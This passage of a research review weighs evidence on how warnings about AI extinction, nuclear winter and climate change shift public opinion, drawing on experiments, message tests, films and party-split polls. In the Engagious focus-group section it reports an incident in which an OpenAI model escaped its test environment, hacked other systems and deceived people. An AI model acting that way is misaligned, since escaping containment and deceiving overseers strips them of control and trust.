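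This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about priorities. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas voters and legislatures have to choose among them. The first two experiments also included rankings, which would test priorities better, but the June experiment dropped them.

Comparing the extinction group with people who saw no headlines also leaves out one way distraction might work in a newspaper. An editor with room for one AI story may run one on extinction instead of one on biased software. Readers then miss what the second story would have told them, even if the first does not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about immediate harms would measure the effect of that substitution.

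Other versions of the objection concern officials and money. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. An experiment on members of the public cannot test whether policymakers are distracted, although the counts of searches and grants from 2023 showed no large diversion. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

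### News of deception and support for a ban

People can also come to support strict limits on AI without hearing about extinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment with 1,985 Americans. One group read short descriptions of campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, for example by impersonating politicians. A second group read about AI in voter outreach, a third read about AI in campaigns' internal work, and a control group read nothing. All participants then answered whether governments should immediately halt all work on powerful AI systems and ban their use "for the time being."

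In the control group, which read nothing, 29 percent agreed, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the true effect could be anywhere between three and fifteen points. Nearly a third of the control group endorsed the statement even though it goes further than the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. But agreeing with a statement in a survey has no consequences, and some of them might have opposed a bill that took away a chatbot they use.

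Jungherr and colleagues ran a further experiment with 4,451 people, about 1,500 each of Democrats, Republicans and independents. They told some participants that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had. Partisans regarded the deception as a violation of norms even when their own party was responsible, but they did not rate that party any lower. In the control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a halt. Being told about the deception significantly increased support among Democrats, whichever party was to blame.

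Party labels therefore did not determine how Democrats reacted to the news. But the news was about a party's misconduct, which is not an elite cue, so the result does not rule out that supporters would follow their leaders' position on AI. An experiment to test whether AI could polarize as climate change did would tell some people that their party's leaders want to restrict AI and others that the same leaders oppose restrictions, then measure whether supporters adopt the position they were told.

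### Extinction or nearer harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should not lead with it, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological tendencies apply to AI.

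An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which messages about AI risk people find most compelling. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

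This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well but cannot show how well any of them works. Respondents had to call one message in each set of four the least compelling, even if all 18 would persuade them to sign a petition or none would, so one of the six themes had to finish last regardless of how effective they were. The survey also relied on people's judgment of what would move them, which can be wrong. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test climate messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. According to LSE, people had said that gentle and polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do worked better in the field trial.

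Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is more favorable to extinction warnings. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show how they react to each part of a script as they hear it. The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to support its warning about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

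In August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped dismissing future catastrophes as implausible fearmongering. If that is right, people do not reject warnings of catastrophe simply because they avoid thinking about death, since the incident made the threat more vivid to participants, yet they became less dismissive.

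The incident was one of several changes. Engagious also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that it is dehumanizing, and openly acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these could have helped, and so could a more receptive set of participants in August. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or mention a control group. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so their responses are not independent.

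Neither test is a full experiment, and both come from people with a stake in the result. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has four authors, two of whom worked for the Seismic Foundation and the others for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The paper aims to mobilize the public in favor of AI regulation, and its acknowledgments name no funder. Engagious does not name the client for its tests, but it calls one script "pro-safety" and the other "opposition," and it began with a hypothesis about how to lead an audience from present worries to the need for regulation.

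The two also tested different things, which partly explains their disagreement. Trippenbach and colleagues tested each extinction message on its own against messages about jobs and children. Engagious used a script that started with jobs, data centers and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI incident and then turned to catastrophe. Both results are consistent with the advice to begin with nearer harms. They conflict over what comes next, because Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that much of the population may be unable to engage with existential risk, however often campaigners repeat the message.

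The Engagious tests also suggest that campaigners may not need to settle this question. In the July groups, participants supported six proposed policies, including federal testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test. Its randomized trial, published in March 2026, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. This is probably the British study that Andrew Ng cites. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that extinction was the weakest theme, but they found that jobs were the strongest. More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial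 signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of the willingness was genuine. The index ranks the harms but does not show how many more signatures each would bring.

Social Change Lab, which found that environmental messages work best, has received support from a climate funder. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, it listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its supporters from the previous year. Random assignment protects the result from most kinds of bias, but the group could still have written its environmental text better than the one on extinction.

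On present evidence, a campaigner with one sentence to persuade a stranger should probably not use it on extinction. Extinction warnings can still have an effect, since the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised concern about extinction. Those experiments measured belief, whereas the message tests were meant to find out what would make people act.

### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

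Warnings of mass death can change views on policy in at least one other case. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Half of each sample first saw graphics summarizing recent research on the cooling and famine that would follow a nuclear war. Everyone then read a fictional news report of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said how the West should respond.

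Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 percent lower in the United States and 13 percent lower in Britain among those who had seen the graphics. These are relative differences. Fewer than one in five people favored retaliation to begin with, so a 16 percent drop is only about three percentage points:

0.19 × 0.16 ≈ 0.03

With about 750 people in each group, a difference of three points within one country could be due to chance, but this is less likely because the results moved in the same direction in both countries. The survey also found that few people had recently heard of nuclear winter, so the graphics were new to most of them, whereas people in the AI experiments were already familiar with news about AI.

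If the effect is real, it is also some evidence against the theory that people shut out reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection by arguing that nuclear war was an exception in the 1980s because millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Few of Ingram's participants can have had such memories. But they answered minutes after seeing the graphics and had no responsibility for the outcome, while a president facing a real attack would have to consider generals, allies and angry voters.

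### Scientists who take sides

Other experiments test how giving a warning affects trust in the person who gives it. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned each of 1,235 Americans to see one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from only reporting a finding to calling for a specific policy.

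The climate scientist's credibility was equally high after five of the six posts, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly across the six posts. So advocacy itself did not hurt his credibility, and the particular policy mattered more. Perhaps his support for nuclear power surprised people who expected a climate scientist to oppose it, or perhaps people disliked nuclear power.

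This result does not guarantee that scientists who give warnings will keep their credibility. With about 200 people per post, the study could easily miss a loss of credibility smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The scientist was also invented and had no past or enemies, unlike Sagan and Hansen. Critics attacked both men by name for years, and a single Facebook post cannot reproduce that.

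The journal *Nature* took a more openly partisan step when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In a summer 2021 experiment with 4,260 Americans, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) told some participants about the endorsement and others about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who read about the design. When offered the journal's articles on how well vaccines worked, they requested them over a third less often. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less.

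Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, so the gap in trust between the two camps widened, and there was little sign that the endorsement altered anyone's opinion of either candidate. Zhang measured requests for articles as well as stated trust, which makes this better evidence of a real loss of trust than ratings alone would be. But the experiment tested the endorsement of a candidate, and neither Sagan's *Parade* article nor Hansen's testimony endorsed one. Together with Kotcher and colleagues' result, it suggests that a scientist risks more by joining a party's campaign than by asking for a policy.

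### One exposure and months of coverage

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's answers within minutes of a single exposure. To predict the effect of a long campaign, one would also need to know how quickly the effect fades. Suppose that each article raises concern by an amount *b*, that a person reads one a week, and that a share *r* of the effect remains a week later. If the articles do not lose their force, then after *n* articles the total effect is

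*b* × (1 − *rⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

The table uses 0.25 for *b*, as in the June experiment on extinction headlines, with invented values for *r*.

| Share remaining after a week | Effect after 1 article | Effect after 12 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.79 |

On a five-point scale, 0.25 is a slight shift and 1.79 a very large one, yet an experiment with a single exposure would give the same result in all three cases. Readers may also tire of a repeated warning, which would make the total smaller. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that their short texts may understate the effect of repeated, emotional coverage.

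By 2024 most people had already come across stories about the dangers of AI, including people in the control groups, so an experiment at that time measured the effect of one more story. The earliest coverage may have had a larger effect, which later experiments cannot measure.

Some researchers have made single-exposure experiments more realistic. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial that used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. The researchers chose the articles at random, favoring those with more readers, so that they would be typical of the news. The environment was more salient to the 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles than to the 649 who had not, but the trial does not show whether it was still on readers' minds a month later.

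Survey participants also read what the researcher gives them. At home, people who find a warning tiresome skip it, and those who seek it out are often already worried, so the average effect on the public may be smaller than in a survey. King and his coauthors avoided this problem because their readers chose which articles to read.

Over months, opponents also have time to reply. The participants in Kotcher and colleagues' study never heard an industry group or a party leader call the scientist a fraud, as Hansen's audience did beginning about a year after his testimony.

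## Before-and-after studies and natural experiments

Studies of real films and news coverage include the effect of opponents' replies, which most survey experiments leave out.

### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, ABC's film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties to win recruits, while conservatives warned of public hysteria. Both sides overestimated the film's effect, and the hotlines for distraught viewers stayed mostly quiet.

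Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after the film. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or defense, and no new antinuclear movement followed. The one surprise was that Reagan benefited from a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the tendency to support the president when the country seems to be in danger.

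*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found much more change, largely because its survey covered feelings and intentions as well as policy. Households were surveyed two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. The salience of nuclear war changed substantially. Respondents thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to. They also felt less able to help prevent one but were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities.

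Many of these changes also occurred among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around the film, which received weeks of coverage. But something else could have caused the changes in both groups. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, for example, and the first interview may have made people think more about nuclear war. Intentions rose most among viewers, which is better evidence that the film itself had an effect.

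Fear of nuclear war did not change views on policy much, partly because many people already agreed with the activists. Overpeck reports that in polls by 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor one. The film gave doubters no new reason to trust the Soviet Union. It also offered no way to prevent a war, so each side could present its own policy as the answer.

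The White House had prepared to do this. Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis describes a memo of November 9 that assigned the National Security Council to write talking points for Reagan's appointees and conservative columnists. Military commanders around the world were to get suggested answers to questions about the film. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC's audience that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had been based on this view for decades. Viewers therefore heard an elite cue within minutes of the warning, which may help explain the rally effect.

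Others interpreted the film according to what they already believed. A television news program followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue, and neither changed its mind. Both thought the film opposed deterrence. The family that favored deterrence called it propaganda, and the family that favored a freeze called it a slap in the face to complacent people.

ABC later made a series with the opposite political slant, *Amerika*, about a Soviet takeover of the United States. The conservative think tank EPPC (1987) reports a poll by William Adams, one of Crossen's coauthors. Before the series, 45 percent said the country spent too much on its military, and 42 percent of viewers said so afterward. The share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15 percent. *The Day After* alarmed conservatives and *Amerika* appealed to them, but neither moved opinion much, so the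 weak effect of *The Day After* probably had little to do with its politics.

The film may have mattered more to Reagan himself. He wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed." According to a CNN report, David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, argues that it changed Reagan's rhetoric within weeks and freed him to speak as an opponent of all nuclear weapons. But Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and he sped up research on his missile shield, which he had announced eight months before the broadcast. He had been saying since 1982 that no one could win a nuclear war, so the film probably strengthened a view he already held.

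### Climate films

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which a sudden storm brings on a new ice age, was far less realistic. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than those who had not. However, people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it.

Jessica Nolan avoided part of this problem by questioning people before and after they watched *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. In a 2010 paper, she reported that the film increased their knowledge, their concern and their willingness to reduce emissions. A second study suggested that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

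Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, measured action directly, using records of 12,902 carbon offsets that the nonprofit Carbonfund sold between March 2006 and March 2008. A carbon offset is a payment toward projects such as renewable energy or reforestation, meant to make up for the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen compared zip codes within 10 miles of one where a theater showed *An Inconvenient Truth* with those farther away.

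Jacobsen compared the change in offset purchases near theaters with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing only places or only dates would not have isolated the film's effect, because people near theaters always bought more offsets and sales were rising everywhere. The table illustrates the method with invented sales figures.

| Zip codes | Two ordinary months | Two months with the film | Growth |
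|---|---|---|---|
| Near a theater | 300 | 540 | × 1.8 |
| Farther away | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |

Without the film, sales near theaters should also have grown by a factor of 1.2. The relative increase is therefore

1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, or 50 percent

Jacobsen's estimate for June and July 2006 was about 50 percent, ranging from 45 to 63 percent depending on the statistical model. The two groups had followed similar trends before the film opened. The estimated effect was larger within five miles of a theater than between five and ten, as would be expected if easier access to the film caused it.

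The film opened more often in liberal areas, so its placement was not random. Jacobsen found no sign that this inflated the result. The estimated effect was somewhat larger in conservative areas, though the difference could be due to chance. People near theaters may also have seen more local reviews and advertising, so the estimate may include the effect of this publicity as well as that of the film.

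By October 2006 the film's effect on offset sales was close to zero. This alone does not show that people lost interest, because most offsets covered a full year and the film had left theaters. Stronger evidence is that sales near theaters did not rise again in June and July 2007, when buyers influenced by the film would have needed new offsets. Carbonfund did not send reminders when offsets expired, so some buyers may have forgotten to renew, but their concern was evidently not strong enough to make them remember.

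The increase was also small in absolute terms. Jacobsen attributes 182 of Carbonfund's sales, worth $16,150, to the film. If other sellers had the same increase, the offsets bought because of the film would equal the yearly emissions of about 5,500 American households, out of more than 100 million.

The film could still have mattered by changing opinion. Jacobsen notes that in Pew polls, the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the planet rose from 41 to 50 percent between June and July 2006. He thinks it plausible that the film caused some of this. It had earned about $22.5 million by the end of September, however, and at roughly $6.50 a ticket that makes

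22,500,000 ÷ 6.50 ≈ 3.5 million tickets

This was little more than 1 percent of the population at the time. Even if the film had changed the mind of every viewer, most of a nine-point rise would have to come from publicity about the film, other events or chance differences between the polls.

### The newspaper strike

News coverage can also influence scientists. In a study announced by the University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1991), the sociologist David Phillips and three collaborators compared 1979 *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that *The New York Times* covered with others of the same type in the same issue. Other researchers cited the covered articles 73 percent more often in the first year after publication, and cited them more often in each of the ten years studied.

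*A scientometric-inspired framework to analyze EurekAlert! press releases* (2023) describes two explanations for why researchers cite articles with news coverage more often. The publicity hypothesis is that coverage causes researchers to cite an article more. The earmark hypothesis is that reporters pick out articles that researchers would have cited anyway.

A strike from August to November 1978 allowed Phillips to test the two explanations. During the strike, the *Times* prepared a reduced edition for its records but did not sell it. Its journalists still chose medical articles to cover, but readers did not see the coverage. If articles covered by the *Times* received extra citations only because journalists were good at spotting important research, the articles chosen during the strike should have received them too. According to UCSD, the comparison ruled out this explanation.

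This is the clearest evidence that influence runs from the press to science as well as from science to the press. But *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a review of the benefits of openness for scientists' careers, describes the study as small and the evidence on news coverage as tentative. With few articles from the strike months, Phillips could have missed a modest advantage in the ones the *Times* chose. Suppose, for example, that those articles would have received 20 percent more citations even without publicity. The effect of publicity in 1979 would then have been

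1.73 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.44

or 44 percent instead of 73. That would still be a large effect.

Without a strike, it is much harder to tell whether publicity increases citations or goes to papers that would have been cited more anyway. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* examined 273 studies and found that those with a press release had about two-thirds more citations, after adjusting for the studies' age. But institutions may issue press releases mainly for their best work. Journalists are also selective: according to *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), the most cited tenth of scientific papers makes up about 38 percent of those covered in mainstream news. *How do the media report cancer research?*, a study of the BBC's website, also looked for an effect on citations but noted how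 hard it is to estimate how often the papers would have been cited without the coverage.

More citations do not necessarily mean more credibility, because scientists also cite papers they think are wrong. Phillips studied medical findings that had already passed review at a leading journal, at a time when researchers could not yet search for papers on the web. His result makes it plausible that publicity for nuclear winter drew more scientists to the subject, but it does not show whether the publicity made them trust Sagan more or less.

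### A talk on AI at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of the audience taken before and after. About 180 people attended, and both sets of answers could be matched for 89 of them.

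For the main question, participants estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change. Participants chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could rise only in large steps. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

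Newcomers changed their estimates the most. The table leaves out the one participant who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

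Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could engage better with the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers. The pattern among the others is clearer and fits the idea that people learn less from hearing an argument they already know.

A split of 29 to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the event may have influenced the answers without persuading people. Participants had just listened for an hour to a speaker who clearly wanted to alarm them, and some may have felt pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. No control group answered twice without hearing the talk, or heard a critic instead. No one surveyed the participants again weeks later, so the change may have faded as quickly as the purchases of carbon offsets did.

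The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend an author's talk about a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument, and the 40 who answered only the first survey may have included some who left unconvinced. The final median of 70 percent is therefore weak evidence about the public.

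Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin moderated. Both had an interest in finding that the event worked. They published the full breakdown and acknowledged most of these weaknesses, but an independent researcher would have had less reason to emphasize the median in the summary.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found a similar short-term change without a live speaker. After reading material about doomsday risks, participants viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that anyone could test AI systems for safety. Their views on the responsibilities of users and developers, and on AI replacing workers, changed little or not at all. This comparison also had no follow-up, but it suggests that readers did not become more negative about every aspect of AI.

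No comparable study of *The AI Doc* appears to have been published. Its theatrical release in March 2026 might have suited Jacobsen's method if theaters showed it in some areas but not others. By September 15, the film was available on Netflix and other streaming services, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The center, whose cofounders appear in the film, says that hundreds of millions of people can now see it easily, a figure that describes potential viewers. Because streaming makes the film available everywhere at once, researchers can no longer compare places with and without it. Podcasts on AI risk present the same difficulty, and their listeners, like the audience at Harvard, chose to hear the argument.

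## Opinion polls on concern, priority and party division

Pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about climate change since 1997, and about AI and human extinction since 2023. The results show whether a change in opinion lasted and on which political side it occurred. Most studies of a single film, article or talk cannot show this.

### How the climate gap opened

The polling firm Gallup asks people when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share who said they already had. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, report the figures up to 2016, and the latest ones come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

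| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

In 1997, 46 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said global warming had begun, according to Dunlap's 2008 article *Climate-Change Views*. Hansen's testimony had made global warming a major story in 1988, so wide coverage alone did not divide the parties on this question.

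Most of the change up to 2008 came from Democrats, who rose 24 points while Republicans fell 6. Republicans moved more on other questions. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming rose from 34 to 59 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 23 to 18 percent. The parties also moved apart on the cause of warming. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans blamed human activity, compared with 90 and 28 percent in 2026. The national figure hardly changed over the same period, from 61 to 64 percent, so it does not show this division.

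The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in March 2026. According to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans attributed climate change to human activity, and the gap had been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. Pew's 54-point gap is smaller than Gallup's 62-point gap, perhaps because Pew let people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure, which nearly three in ten did. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that Democrats are also much more likely than Republicans to perceive harm from climate change.

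### Which cues divided the parties?

Dunlap attributes the party gap over climate change to party leaders and commentators. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had voted somewhat differently on the environment since 1970, and the difference became noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994. Among the public, the gap began to widen in the late 1990s. Around the time of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh began to attack the evidence for warming and the proposals to cut emissions. Politicians therefore divided before voters did, as the theory of elite cues predicts. Krosnick, Malka and Yeager also considered the pattern consistent with citizens following their own side's leaders. But Dunlap and colleagues note that scholars still disagree about the direction of influence, because activists and primary voters can also push politicians toward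 more extreme positions.

John McCain, who won the Republican nomination for president in 2008, had proposed laws to limit carbon emissions. Dunlap wondered that spring whether Republican voters would move toward his position. Instead, the share of Republicans who said the effects of warming had begun fell from 42 percent in March 2008 to 32 percent a year later. This was only a partial test, because by then McCain had lost and the most prominent advocate of climate legislation was a Democratic president, Barack Obama.

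Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's 2021 explanation fits this drop better. They found that Republican doubt about climate change followed cues from Democratic politicians. Voters who distrust Democrats may doubt a claim because Al Gore or Barack Obama supports it, even if no Republican leader has said anything. If this is right, scientists can lose one party's voters when the other party's politicians champion their warning, even if the science and their presentation of it stay the same.

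However, the Gallup figures from those years only weakly support this explanation. From 2008 to 2010 the Republican share fell 13 points, but the Democratic share also fell 6, and the recession probably affected both. That leaves about 7 points for causes that affected Republicans alone. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people each year, perhaps 300 from each party, so the margin of error on a change in the gap was about 10 points, and chance could account for all 7.

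Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* did not start the party division, which appeared in polls before the film opened in May 2006. By 2004, the party gap on whether the news exaggerated global warming had already reached 38 points. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity had also fallen, from 52 percent in 2003 to 44 percent in March 2006. Gore himself may still have contributed, since he had been speaking about the climate for years and was vice president during the Kyoto negotiations.

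Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle (2017) studied how politicians and the media affected public concern about climate change between 2001 and 2013. They treated news coverage as partly a result of what politicians say and do, and as a way for politicians to influence the public. An analyst who compared only coverage and concern could therefore attribute to journalists an effect that began in Congress. Because Carmichael and Brulle measured concern across the whole country, their results cannot explain why the parties moved apart.

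### Fear that AI will end the human race

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

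YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 people for the April 2023 figure, days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME. That November, it surveyed 1,989 people (YouGov, 2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the survey from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives both figures for 2025.

Concern fell ten points from its first peak, far more than chance would explain. Campaigners kept warning about AI during those months, but the letters of 2023 were no longer news. The decline resembles the way Downs described public interest fading, although his theory was about attention and YouGov asked about worry.

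The rise in 2025 needs more care. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June survey of 1,112 people. If the margin was the same in March, the margin for the difference between the two surveys is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The rise was 6 points, so it barely exceeds the margin. Because YouGov rounds its percentages, the actual rise could have been anywhere between 5 and 7. The late 2024 survey helps, since its result was almost the same as the one in March. Together, the two surveys average 36.5 percent, with a margin of 4 ÷ √2, or about 2.8 points. The June figure is 6.5 points higher, and the margin for that comparison is

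√(2.8² + 4²) ≈ 4.9 points

The rise was therefore probably real, and answers to another YouGov question support this. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, with readings of 40 and then 41 percent in between. One unusual sample could not have produced such a steady climb. All of these margins of error assume that, after weighting, YouGov's volunteers answer as a random sample would.

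*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cannot explain the rise, because it came out on September 16, 2025, eleven weeks after the June survey. *AI 2027* appeared in April, between the two surveys, so it could have had some influence. But Americans were also becoming more worried about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity. Fear of extinction seems to have grown as part of a wider distrust of AI, which suggests that a scenario about extinction was not the main cause.

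In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36 percent of everyone surveyed. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI comes from ignorance, though people who read alarming articles may be more likely to say they know a great deal.

Polls from September 2026 give much higher figures, but they used different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk in a poll taken after new warnings from the industry. A system that "could potentially threaten" survival is a much less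 extreme prospect than one that ends the human race, so these polls do not show that concern rose from 43 to 73 percent in fifteen months.

Answers to questions about extinction can also suggest firmer beliefs than people hold. In another YouGov survey, 44 percent of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent said so of nuclear weapons and 25 percent of an alien invasion. People are more selective when they have to choose. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey from that August, let respondents pick at most three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent picked nuclear war and 34 percent climate change.

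### Liberals move and conservatives stay

The change since 2023 looks very different on the two sides of American politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The gap, counted as liberals minus conservatives, therefore changed from

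42 − 45 = −3 points

to

61 − 44 = 17 points

That is a shift of 20 points, of which liberals account for 19 and conservatives for 1. Even if only 300 liberals and 300 conservatives answered each time, the margin of error on the shift would be about 15 points after allowing for weighting, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The party split seems to be recent. In the 2024 experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, Republicans who had read nothing about AI were more willing than Democrats to halt work on powerful systems. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and behavior, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about the danger that any technology would end the human race. In September, YouGov's *Many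 Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. These questions differ too much to form a series, but the results suggest that most of the gap opened within about a year.

The AI gap has so far opened much as the climate gap did between 1997 and 2008, when Democrats moved 24 points toward the scientists' view and Republicans moved 6 points away from it. The AI gap grew faster, although it is a difference in worry between ideological groups, while the climate gap is a difference in belief between parties. There has not yet been a sharp drop like the one in Republican belief in warming in 2009 and 2010.

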